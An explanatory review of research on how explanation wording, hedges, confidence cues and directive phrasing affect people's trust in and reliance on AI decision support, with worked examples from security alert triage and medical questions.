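# How explanation wording and the frequency of high-confidence alerts affect trust in AI decision support

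## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured

AI decision support is software that recommends a decision and leaves a person to make it. Doctors use it to read scans, lenders to judge loan applications, and employers to sort candidates. The person is usually meant to catch the system's mistakes and still benefit from its correct answers. Whether they do depends partly on how good the system is, and partly on how the recommendation is worded, what explanation comes with it, what number or label shows the system's confidence, and how often that label reads "high".

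An analyst who monitors a company's computer network might spend the day reviewing automated warnings, such as a login from an unfamiliar country or a program that has begun to encrypt files. Most are harmless. An AI tool recommends escalating or dismissing each warning and gives a sentence or two of reasons, perhaps with a percentage. The analyst can follow the recommendation or do the opposite. If the tool recommends dismissing a real break-in and the analyst agrees, an intruder stays in the network. If it correctly recommends dismissal and the analyst escalates anyway, a colleague loses an hour. When deciding, the analyst can't be certain which recommendations are wrong.

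### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish trust from reliance, though everyday speech uses "trust" for both. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review that studies of AI advice still build on, define trust as an attitude, the belief that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, what the person does with the output. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by counting choices.

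Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act. Trust is the attitude, and other factors can intervene before the act. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or setting it up is more work than doing the job by hand. Reliance can also occur without trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

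Reliance can fail in two directions. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who studied how people work with automation, named them misuse (relying on a system where one should not) and disuse (rejecting what it can do). Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let a faulty navigation system carry it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is a group of paper-mill operators who refused to use automated controllers. Research on AI advice mostly prefers plainer words. Over-reliance means accepting outputs that are wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting outputs that are right. (Alarm researchers have a related term, compliance, for acting when an alert appears.)

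### Two meanings of calibration

Lee and See describe trust as calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. In this report, trust calibration also covers behaviour, so it means how closely a user's trust or reliance matches the system's reliability.

Machine-learning researchers use "calibration" to describe the model rather than the user's trust. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that nine in ten of the outputs it labels 90% are right. Calibrated percentages do not help an analyst who never looks at them, and they are not necessarily useful to one who does. If a tool that is right 80% of the time printed "80%" beside every recommendation, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the analyst would learn nothing about which recommendations to doubt.

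A user needs more than the right overall level of trust. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability, and "temporal specificity" for how closely it follows changes in capability from moment to moment. The behavioural counterpart is discrimination, the ability to accept right outputs more often than wrong ones. A user's trust can be calibrated overall without discrimination, and simple arithmetic shows the consequences.

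### From acceptance to accuracy

Let p be the system's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are right. Let a be the share of right outputs that the user accepts, and b the share of wrong outputs that the user accepts. Then b is the rate of over-reliance, 1 − a is the rate of under-reliance, and the gap a − b is a simple measure of discrimination. In a task with two options, where rejecting an output means choosing the other option, a user can end up correct either by accepting a right output or by rejecting a wrong one:

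user accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

Schoeffer and colleagues build their framework on the same sum, which they write as correct adherence plus correct overriding.

Suppose the tool is right on 80 of 100 warnings, and the analyst accepts 90% of its right recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones. The analyst accepts 72 right recommendations and rejects 8 wrong ones, and so decides 80 warnings correctly, the same number as the tool would alone. Suppose a change to the interface then shifts the analyst's behaviour in one of three ways.

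| Analyst's behaviour | a | b | a − b | Outputs accepted | User accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 84% | 80% |
| General encouragement | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 91% | 81% |
| General discouragement | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 74% | 74% |
| Better discrimination | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 78% | 86% |

General encouragement raises accuracy by a point even though the analyst has become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. This happens because right outputs outnumber wrong ones four to one, so one point gained on a offsets four points lost on b. With a tool that is right only 60% of the time, the same shift in behaviour would lower accuracy from 70% to 67%. A small gain in accuracy can therefore reflect the tool's error rate more than the user's judgement.

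Averages of trust are even less informative. General discouragement lowers acceptance to 74% and reduces accuracy by six points, while better discrimination lowers acceptance to 78% and raises accuracy by six points. A researcher who knew only that people had become warier, or that their average rating on a questionnaire had fallen by half a point, could not tell which had happened. To show that calibration has improved, researchers need to measure a and b separately, or at least measure trust alongside the reliability it is supposed to match.

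*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding natural-language explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance, meaning acceptance of right advice and rejection of wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The paper warns against reading this gain as an improved ability to tell right advice from wrong. The effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). The worked example shows how such a gain can arise without that improvement.

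Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate the general point with two hypothetical interventions. The AI is right 70% of the time. Users cannot tell its correct advice from its incorrect advice and accept half of it, so their accuracy is 50%. One intervention cuts acceptance to 30%, and users accept only correct advice. The other raises acceptance to 90%, but all the advice they still reject is correct. Both interventions raise accuracy to 60%.

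If users cannot tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, a and b are equal, and the formula reduces to a straight line that rises with the acceptance rate to a maximum of p. These users do best by accepting every recommendation, and they can never expect to be more accurate than the system. An analyst who knew that the tool was right 80% of the time, and accepted a random 80% of its recommendations, would look perfectly calibrated overall but would decide only 68% of warnings correctly.

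Participants in experiments sometimes accept an AI's wrong advice about as often as its right advice. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues on static and interactive explanations, in which the AI was right in about 67% of cases. With static explanations, participants accepted 85.9% of the AI's advice and reached an accuracy of 61.5%. These figures imply that participants accepted about 85% of the right advice and 87% of the wrong advice.

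Accuracy has other weaknesses as a measure. A user can beat the AI by luck. If the AI is right on seven of ten decisions and the user blindly accepts seven of its outputs, Schoeffer and colleagues put the chance of this at 18.3%. Accuracy can also mislead when nearly all warnings are harmless, because an analyst who dismisses every one scores very well but catches no intruders. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest measures that can weight one kind of error more heavily than the other. The formula also holds only for two options, because with three or more, a user who rejects a wrong output must still find the right answer.

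### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

There is a subtler difficulty with b. It counts every wrong output that the user went along with, including those where the user would have made the same mistake unaided. Schemmer and colleagues argue that being talked into an error differs, ethically as well as practically, from sharing one, and that only a record of the user's own first answer can separate them. Their method has two steps. The user decides alone, sees the AI's advice, and then decides again. Two measures come out of it:

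relative AI reliance = (switches to right advice after a wrong first answer) ÷ (all cases of a wrong first answer and right advice)

relative self-reliance = (right first answers kept against wrong advice) ÷ (all cases of a right first answer and wrong advice)

Both run from 0 to 1, and Schemmer and colleagues use the two together as the measure of how appropriate reliance is. They exclude all cases where the user's first answer matches the AI's advice, because if the user keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves.

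The worked example shows how these measures relate to a and b. Suppose the analyst's unaided answers are right 70% of the time, whether or not the tool is right, and that the analyst never abandons an answer the tool confirms. Of the 80 right recommendations, 56 confirm the analyst's answer and 24 contradict it. The analyst accepts 72 of the 80, so 16 of the 24 led to a switch, and relative AI reliance is 67%. Of the 20 wrong recommendations, 6 match a mistake the analyst had already made and 14 contradict a right answer. The analyst keeps the right answer in 8 of those 14 cases, so relative self-reliance is 57%. The analyst accepts 12 wrong recommendations, but half of them match the analyst's own mistake and involve no persuasion. The analyst rejects 8 wrong recommendations and 8 right ones, so the analyst and tool together do no better than the tool alone.

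A user who always switches to the AI's advice has perfect relative AI reliance and zero relative self-reliance, and a user who never switches has the opposite. An improvement in one measure is therefore weak evidence of better-calibrated trust unless the other holds steady. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples went with higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only pointed to features of the case. But relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation, so people were switching more both when it helped and when it hurt.

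Neither measure counts mistakes that the analyst and the tool share, and these may matter a good deal in practice. If the analyst is initially inclined to dismiss a real break-in and the tool agrees, neither measure registers the failure, although a second opinion would have been most useful in such a case. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) list all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer and show that research traditions classify them differently. The view they call traditional counts a shared mistake as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues' scheme does not classify it. The same analyst thus over-relies on 60% of wrong recommendations by the traditional count (12 of 20) and on 43% by Schemmer and colleagues' count (6 of 14). One cannot compare percentages from different experiments without knowing which count the researchers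 used.

Asking people for a first answer also changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people may anchor on that answer and take too little account of the AI. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that requiring a first answer reduced over-reliance, but *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found more over-reliance among people who had to answer first. It is therefore unclear in which direction a first answer distorts reliance, which is a problem because 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a procedure with two or more steps.

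Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures in an experiment where 200 people recruited online each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The adviser was a support vector machine, an older kind of statistical classifier. It was right on 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers chose the 16 so that half its advice was wrong. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw the words that had most influenced it, highlighted in the text. Highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which was not significant.

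Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations did more than make people follow the AI more often, since that alone would also have reduced relative self-reliance. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. With standard errors of about three points in each group, a fall in self-reliance as large as the nine-point gain is still plausible. Spillner and colleagues, who also highlighted the features behind each recommendation, later found no significant effect of explanations on over-reliance.

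Simpler measures remain common. The agreement rate is how often the final answer matches the advice, and the switch rate is how often people change their answer when the advice contradicts it. Raees and Papangelis found each in 8 of their 22 studies. Neither measure depends on whether the advice was right. The weight of advice, used for numerical estimates, is how far a person moves from their own figure towards the AI's.

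All of these measures assume that the user can either accept or reject an output. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that this assumption fits poorly with chatbots built on language models. A user may accept one claim in a paragraph, doubt another, and be influenced by the overall framing when asking the next question. The accept-or-reject measures still work for a tool that must recommend either escalation or dismissal, but they do not capture what the analyst takes from the accompanying text.

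### Why questionnaires and behaviour diverge

In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, the highlighted words changed what people did but not their reported trust, which was 4.45 on a seven-point scale without explanations and 4.40 with them. People who reported more trust had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, though both associations were small. In other words, they tended to accept more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong.

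Spillner and colleagues asked 298 people to judge whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right about 11 of them. The participants then filled in a trust questionnaire. Reported trust correlated with both the agreement rate and the switch rate at only r = 0.25, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation in each. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a stronger correlation, r = 0.425, between people's ratings of their own reliance and how often they followed the AI, but this still accounts for only about 18% of the variation.

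This is partly because people can agree with an AI without trusting it. Spillner and colleagues note that a user whose own judgement usually matches the AI's will show a high agreement rate even if they never defer to it. Such a user might report high trust because the tool keeps confirming what they think, or low trust for some unrelated reason. In addition, participants who rated their own knowledge of the subject as low reported less trust in the AI but relied on it just as much. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes earlier research showing that people also accept advice despite reservations about the system. They may be short of time, or less confident in themselves than in the system.

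Some of the gap between trust and reliance is probably noise, because each participant in Spillner and colleagues' study made only fifteen decisions. If every participant had a 73% chance of agreeing with the AI on each case, individual agreement rates would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The observed standard deviation was 12.5. Such a noisy measure lowers the correlation, so the true correlation between trust and reliance is higher than the reported 0.25, perhaps by a lot. It still seems safe to treat the two as different things.

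Trust and reliance can also change at different speeds. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to AI errors and then tracked their behaviour. In that experiment (Klingbeil et al., 2024), reliance fell less than trust ratings did. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that users who report losing confidence in a tool may still follow its advice.

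Even if people answered a trust questionnaire honestly and consistently, it would be hard to judge calibration from their answers, because trust ratings and accuracy are measured in different units. Spillner and colleagues' participants gave an average trust rating of 3.22 out of 5 to a system that was right 73% of the time, but those two figures don't show whether the rating was too high or too low. Ratings can show whether people trust a better system more than a worse one, but testing calibration for a single tool requires looking at which of its outputs people accept.

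## What was observed in a simulated security operations centre

Analysts who review automated warnings usually work in a security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and responds to those it finds. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) describes three tiers of analyst in most centres. Tier 1 analysts do triage: they look briefly at each alert and either close it or pass it up. Tier 2 investigates the alerts that tier 1 passes up, and tier 3 searches for attackers that no alert has revealed.

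Triage is hard partly because harmless and hostile activity can look the same. In one of Rastogi and colleagues' examples, a user fails twice to log in from outside the company, succeeds 30 seconds later, and then starts moving large files. The user could be either an intruder with a stolen password or an employee who mistyped their own.

Analysts also have very little time for each alert. Rastogi and colleagues cite an average of 3,832 alerts a day, of which centres ignore 62%. To examine them all, a centre would have to settle one every 23 seconds, day and night. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that only a negligible fraction are real compromises. Closing an alert is therefore nearly always right, and analysts get little practice at recognising the exceptions.

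An AI tool that recommends which alerts to close is attractive in these conditions, but also risky. In interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), 25 practitioners said their worries shifted from false alarms to attacks missed through over-reliance as they delegated more to language models.

### The triage tool and the alerts

In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) simulated a security operations centre to observe how trust changed over a series of decisions. Each participant worked alone for a single session and saw one alert at a time. Some alerts were clearly harmless or clearly malicious, and others were borderline or deliberately misleading.

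For each alert, an AI tool recommended a priority and severity and gave a brief explanation. Like many commercial tools, it conveyed confidence through language, visual emphasis and the consistency of its recommendations rather than explicit probabilities. Its advice was good at some points in the session and poor at others. The researchers avoided describing the tool beforehand as reliable or unreliable. They also left out ticketing systems, collaboration tools and outside intelligence feeds so that participants could concentrate on triage.

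Software logged each decision, how long it took, and whether the participant followed the recommendation. The researchers also periodically asked participants to explain their reasoning aloud, and held a short debriefing at the end. These spoken accounts give some idea of why participants accepted a recommendation, which the logs don't record.

Two patterns were most common. Some participants relied increasingly on the tool. They decided faster, departed from its advice less often, and called their decisions "obvious". Others received a misleading recommendation early on and kept checking and overriding the tool even after its advice improved. A few participants alternated between the two patterns.

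### Effects of wording and frequent confidence

Malamas and Koutras found that participants accepted recommendations in assertive language more often than those hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Several participants mentioned the tool's tone when they justified accepting its advice. Assertive wording also swayed some who had earlier expressed scepticism.

The frequency of high-confidence alerts, which the interface marked as very likely to be right, also seemed to affect trust. Participants moved more quickly towards accepting outputs automatically when most of the outputs in a sequence were high-confidence. When confidence varied, they built up trust more slowly and considered the outputs more carefully. They were also more likely to follow recommendations that stood out visually or matched the tool's earlier output, even in borderline cases, though they rarely mentioned these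 features when explaining their decisions.

Malamas and Koutras conclude that such cues amplify participants' existing stances. People inclined to rely on the tool were especially responsive to confident framing, while resistant participants took cautious phrasing as confirmation of their doubts. This is slightly inconsistent with the finding about sceptics, since assertive wording apparently moved some of them away from their existing stance.

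### What the simulation can establish

These findings are plausible, but Malamas and Koutras do not report the number of participants, effect sizes or statistical tests, so readers cannot tell whether assertive wording raised acceptance slightly or substantially. The participants were familiar with technical systems and alert-based interfaces, but not all were professional analysts.

Malamas and Koutras also compare people who met an early misleading recommendation with people who did not, even though they state that all participants saw the same alerts in the same order, with the same behaviour from the tool. They may have grouped participants by whether they noticed the error. If so, the people who noticed may have been more careful or more sceptical from the start, and would have overridden the tool more often anyway.

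The fixed sequence is a bigger problem for the claim about wording, because if everyone saw the same alert with the same wording, assertive and hedged recommendations always concerned different alerts. Suppose the tool wrote assertively about 20 clear alerts and hedged on 10 borderline ones, and participants ignored the wording. They might still accept 90% of the recommendations on clear alerts and 60% on borderline ones, because they could see for themselves which cases were doubtful. Acceptance would then be 30 points higher for assertive recommendations, even though the wording had no effect.

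Malamas and Koutras write that the cues affected decisions even when alert quality stayed the same. The study may have included some borderline alerts with confident wording and others with hedged wording. But they describe no procedure for matching the alerts, and even matched alerts would have appeared at different points in the session.

The claim about frequency has the same weakness. Because the alerts came in only one order, each run of confident outputs always fell at the same point in the session. People tend to get faster as they learn a task, and the alerts in these runs may well have been easy ones that were sensible to accept quickly. Malamas and Koutras do not report acceptance separately for right and wrong recommendations, so it is unclear whether faster acceptance meant more over-reliance or just less wasted effort.

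The amplification claim requires even stronger evidence. Malamas and Koutras classified participants as reliant or resistant by how they responded to the tool, then described how each group responded to its cues. Some of the difference between the groups could come from this classification, since people who accept most recommendations will also accept most of the confident ones.

Three of the works they cite in support do not appear where their reference list places them. They cite a 2024 paper by Lai and colleagues for the effect of presentation on trust, but dblp's *IEEE Transactions on Visualization and Computer Graphics, Volume 30* (2024), a bibliographic listing, shows unrelated papers on those pages. INFORMS's *Research Spotlights*, the publisher's contents page for another journal, also shows unrelated articles where a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues on early system performance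 (not the hotel-review experiment) should be. A 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues, cited for the claim that failures weigh more than successes, is missing from the relevant issue in dblp's *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction, Volume 31* (2024). The references may be garbled versions of real ones, but they add nothing to the evidence until someone traces the originals.

The spoken accounts are the most reliable evidence. They show that some people noticed the tool's tone and treated it as a reason to accept advice, but not how often this changed a decision.

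### Other studies of security triage

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports quantitative data on explanation wording. In the study, 34 people tried to identify phishing emails with help from Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, and another 24 looked for intrusions in network data with help from GPT-4, released the same year. All 24 had studied computer science, but none was a professional security analyst.

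In the phishing task, the researchers coded 138 pairs of questions and answers. They classed 49% of the model's answers as definitive, with phrasing such as "This is a phishing email". The odds that participants followed the advice were nearly five times as high when the phrasing was definitive (logistic regression, β = 1.57, p = 0.026).

But the model generated its own phrasing, which may have been more definite for emails that participants also found obvious. Also, 12% of its answers were inconclusive and gave users no verdict to follow, which alone could make tentative language look less persuasive. Tariq and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically vary the style of interaction.

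Across both tasks, the researchers counted 28 cases in which participants corrected a wrong answer after right advice, 14 in which they kept a wrong answer despite right advice, and 8 in which they abandoned a right answer for wrong advice. The first two counts give a relative AI reliance of 67%. Relative self-reliance is unknown because the researchers do not count the cases in which someone kept a right answer against wrong advice. They attribute many of the failures to tone, saying that participants followed confident errors and disregarded cautious correct answers, but do not break these cases down by wording.

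In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026), who works at the security company Palo Alto Networks, assigned the format of the explanations participants saw. Twelve analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four in each of four formats. One format showed confidence as bars and colour gradients, and another gave two or three sentences of reasons. A counterfactual format stated what would have changed the recommendation, and a hybrid showed a confidence bar and let users open the reasons underneath.

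| Format | Accuracy | Trust rating (0–100) | Initial judgements changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written reasons | 71% | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 77.9 | 23% |

Rajhans labels the trust column "trust calibration", but the scores come from a questionnaire and measure only how much people trusted the AI. Rajhans does not report how often the AI was right, or how often people accepted its right and wrong recommendations. The formats also differed in how much information they gave, so the table can't isolate the effect of showing confidence.

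The statistics also look surprisingly strong. Rajhans reports an F statistic (the ratio of differences between formats to leftover noise) of 18.42 for accuracy. Each person gave only four right-or-wrong answers in each format, so these averages would typically produce a value of about 3 if the alerts were similarly difficult. The higher value would require unusually uniform scores, which could happen if some alerts were trivial and others nearly impossible. Rajhans does caution that the sample is small.

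In one of the resulting guidelines, Rajhans advises against binary "high risk" and "low risk" signals on the grounds that they encouraged premature acceptance or rejection. The prototype deliberately avoided binary labels, so the experiment did not test them.

Analysts' stated preferences are useful background, but they are not evidence of what improves their decisions. Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 practitioners and interviewed 24. Analysts preferred short summaries and clear next steps during triage, and some wanted to know what a confidence percentage was based on. Participants were also willing to accept less accurate AI outputs if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. If they behaved that way at work, a convincing explanation could increase over-reliance.

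Larger studies with security tools have mostly addressed other questions, such as how much an assistant helps and how people use it, rather than the effects of its phrasing. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes Microsoft's 2023 trial of a GPT-4 assistant with 149 novices, who worked 25.9% faster and were 7% more accurate. It also describes a field study of 45 analysts who sent GPT-4 3,090 queries over ten months, most often for help understanding commands.

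*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) addresses confidence more directly. It reports that poorly aligned confidence displays can increase missed attacks even when the detection model stays the same. However, its evidence comes from two classifiers on a standard network dataset, not from analysts using the displays.

Of these studies, only Rajhans assigned people to see confidence in one form rather than another. None randomly assigned assertive or hedged wording to the same alert, or varied how often the tool expressed high confidence while keeping its accuracy the same.

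### Four claims to test separately

Malamas and Koutras's account of presentation contains several claims, and each could be true without the others.

- **Assertive wording increases acceptance.** Researchers would need to show the same recommendation in both wordings to randomly chosen participants, and count acceptance separately when it is right and when it is wrong.
- **Frequent high-confidence alerts speed up automatic acceptance.** A test would change the share of outputs marked as high-confidence while keeping the alerts and the tool's accuracy the same. It would also need a comparison group to show how much people speed up through practice alone.
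- **Varied confidence makes people more careful.** Variation might help because it tells people which outputs to doubt, or simply because it interrupts a habit. Comparing labels that track the tool's accuracy with the same labels in random order would separate these explanations.
- **Cues amplify an existing stance.** Researchers could measure each person's stance before any cues appear, or create it by randomly assigning good or bad early experiences with the tool. They could then vary the wording and see whether reliant and resistant participants respond differently.

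## Hedged, assertive and directive wording

Researchers outside security have randomly assigned different wordings of the same advice, using medical questions, calls to a crisis line and a puzzle game. Their results are easier to interpret than those of the security studies.

The wording of an explanation can vary independently in at least three ways. It can express more or less certainty, as in "This login is harmless" and "I'm not sure, but this login looks harmless". It can attribute doubt to the speaker ("I'm not sure") or to the facts ("It's not clear"). It can also give an instruction ("Dismiss this alert") or a description ("The employee has used this device before").

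*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) summarises a linguistic account in which speakers use hedges to indicate how far they commit themselves to a statement. A language model can produce the same hedge whether or not its answer is likely to be wrong. A hedge's effect on readers is therefore a separate question from whether it carries any information.

### Hedges placed at random

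Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, varied both certainty and grammatical person. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer from memory. A fictional search engine gave an answer to each question, and four of the eight answers were wrong. The researchers had adapted them all from responses Microsoft's Copilot in Bing gave in July 2023. Participants could also follow links in the answers or search the internet themselves.

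One group saw plain answers beginning "Yes" or "No". For two other groups, a hedge replaced the opening word in a random half of the answers. One of these groups saw a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and the other saw an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). Both right and wrong answers were hedged, so the hedges didn't help participants tell which answers to doubt. A fourth group had no AI.

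First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised participants' accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges lowered agreement to 77.6% and raised accuracy to 67.9%, but neither change was statistically significant. Within the impersonal group, however, participants agreed clearly less often with hedged answers (70.9%) than with unhedged ones (84.7%).

These averages determine a, the share of right AI answers that people accepted, and b, the share of wrong AI answers they accepted. When the AI is right half the time, agreement is (a + b)/2 and the accuracy formula reduces to (a + 1 − b)/2, so a = agreement + accuracy − 0.5 and b = agreement − accuracy + 0.5. Kim and colleagues also estimated accuracy separately for right and wrong AI answers, which provides a check on a and b.

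| Group | Right answers accepted, implied | Right answers accepted, reported | Wrong answers accepted, implied | Wrong answers accepted, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 94.8% | 88.5% | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| First-person hedges | 97.6% | 90.2% | 52.0% | 52.2% |
| Impersonal hedges | 95.5% | 88.7% | 59.7% | 59.9% |

The two methods give almost identical figures for wrong answers. For right answers, the reported figures are six or seven points lower, probably because the percentages are estimates from separate regression models and need not add up. By either method, first-person hedges reduced over-reliance by about 15 points and did not increase under-reliance. The breakdown was exploratory and used only four questions of each kind, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

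### Why an uninformative hedge can help

Random hedges helped people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, which may seem odd. If people had simply discounted the hedged answers, they would have rejected right and wrong ones equally often, and with an AI that is right half the time, their accuracy would not have changed.

The most likely explanation is that people responded to the hedges by looking for other evidence. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 23.0% of the unhedged answers and 34.1% of the hedged ones, while the share of answers they based partly on the AI fell from 73.2% to 57.4%. Searching worked well on these questions. Participants without AI reported searching for 92.9% of them and got 74.2% right, more than the AI and slightly more than any group that used it.

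First-person hedges also seem to have made people more careful about answers that carried no hedge. Participants who saw first-person hedges accepted 56.4% of unhedged wrong answers, compared with 67.0% in the group that never saw hedges and 67.2% in the group that saw impersonal ones. This added caution would explain why first-person hedges had a clear effect between groups but a small, non-significant one within the first-person group, where agreement was 79.5% for unhedged answers and 73.4% for hedged ones. The estimates are rough because each participant saw only about two answers of each kind.

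With a better AI, the same hedges could do harm. Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 8.4 points and acceptance of right answers by 3.7 (the paper's text implies 3.0). The effect on accuracy depends on how common each kind of answer is:

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × (fall in b) − p × (fall in a)

When the AI is right 50% of the time, a first-person hedge produces a net gain of about 2 points. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 95% of the time, the hedge would produce a net loss of about 3 points, because there would be 19 right answers to doubt for every wrong one. The break-even point is an AI accuracy of roughly 70%. Impersonal hedges lowered acceptance of right answers by 11.7 points and of wrong answers by 15.2. Their break-even point is about 57%, and the net loss at 95% would be about 10 points.

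The comparison between groups is more favourable to hedging. Acceptance of right answers did not fall in that comparison, so hedging would still help slightly if the AI were right 95% of the time. But that result probably depended on how useful it was to check the AI's answers. A search that leads to the right answer three times in four can help correct an AI that is right half the time, but it is a poor check on one that is right 95% of the time.

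Counting every error equally may also be wrong. Based on the within-group figures, random first-person hedges would still do more good than harm at 95% accuracy if accepting a wrong answer were more than about eight times as harmful as rejecting a right one. For an analyst, missing an intruder could easily be more harmful than eight wasted investigations. Even so, it would be better to hedge the outputs most likely to be wrong.

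### Who is speaking

An effect of grammatical person on reliance is plausible, but Kim and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish it. They conclude that grammatical perspective matters because first-person hedges had significant effects on agreement and accuracy and impersonal ones did not. However, when they compared the two hedged groups directly, they found no significant difference in either measure.

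The two sets of phrases also differed in more than their pronouns. Some first-person hedges contained "I would guess", which sounds less certain than "it seems like", the phrase in every impersonal hedge. The word "guess" could explain part of any difference between the effects of the two sets.

Grammatical person affected willingness to use the system. On a five-point scale, the first-person group averaged 2.91, compared with 3.25 for the group without hedges and 3.36 for the impersonal group. One participant called the system "very non-committal" and felt unable to trust it. But the groups did not differ measurably in how capable or honest they thought the system was.

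Participants' explanations for the hedges suggest a reason. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the uncertainty to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question (52% compared with 41%). People may read "I'm not sure" as an admission of weakness and "It's not clear" as information about the question.

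Earlier studies also found effects of first-person wording, though their settings are hard to compare. In a 2022 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, described by Kim and colleagues, an assistant named ShapeBot presented its reasoning as either "I think" or "ShapeBot thinks", and the wording affected reliance. In marketing, Oba and Berger (2022) found first-person hedges such as "I feel like" more persuasive than impersonal ones. If the first person makes any message more engaging, it could strengthen unjustified claims as well as warnings. Kim and colleagues therefore advise caution about first-person expressions of confidence.

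### Instructions and descriptions

An AI can also influence people by telling them which action to take. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 lay people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, all about a man in a mental-health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers advised participants to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent. The man's race and religion varied at random between participants.

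Some participants received no advice. The others saw output from GPT-2, a 2019 language model that the researchers had fine-tuned into a biased and an unbiased version. Only the biased version suggested calling the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men. The output was either an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a descriptive flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

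Without advice, neither clinicians nor lay people showed a measurable bias. With instructions from the biased model, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. For lay people, the odds were 1.55 and 1.72 times as high. With flags from the same biased model, neither group showed a measurable disparity.

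Adam and colleagues also estimated how much a suggestion to call the police raised the odds that participants did so. An odds ratio of 1 means the suggestion had no effect.

| Participants | Instruction, unbiased model | Instruction, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Lay people | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

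At these ratios, a clinician who would otherwise call the police in 40% of cases would do so in about 65% after an instruction from the biased model and in about 37% after a flag.

For lay people, the flags removed nearly all the AI's influence, whether the model was biased or not. That protects people from bad advice but deprives them of good advice. Clinicians still responded to flags from the unbiased model and ignored those from the biased one, which looks more like telling good advice from bad. But judging by the published confidence intervals, the difference between 1.57 and 0.87 is at the edge of statistical significance. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model may simply have raised more flags than clinicians found reasonable. The calls had no agreed right answers, so nobody can calculate over-reliance and under-reliance from these results.

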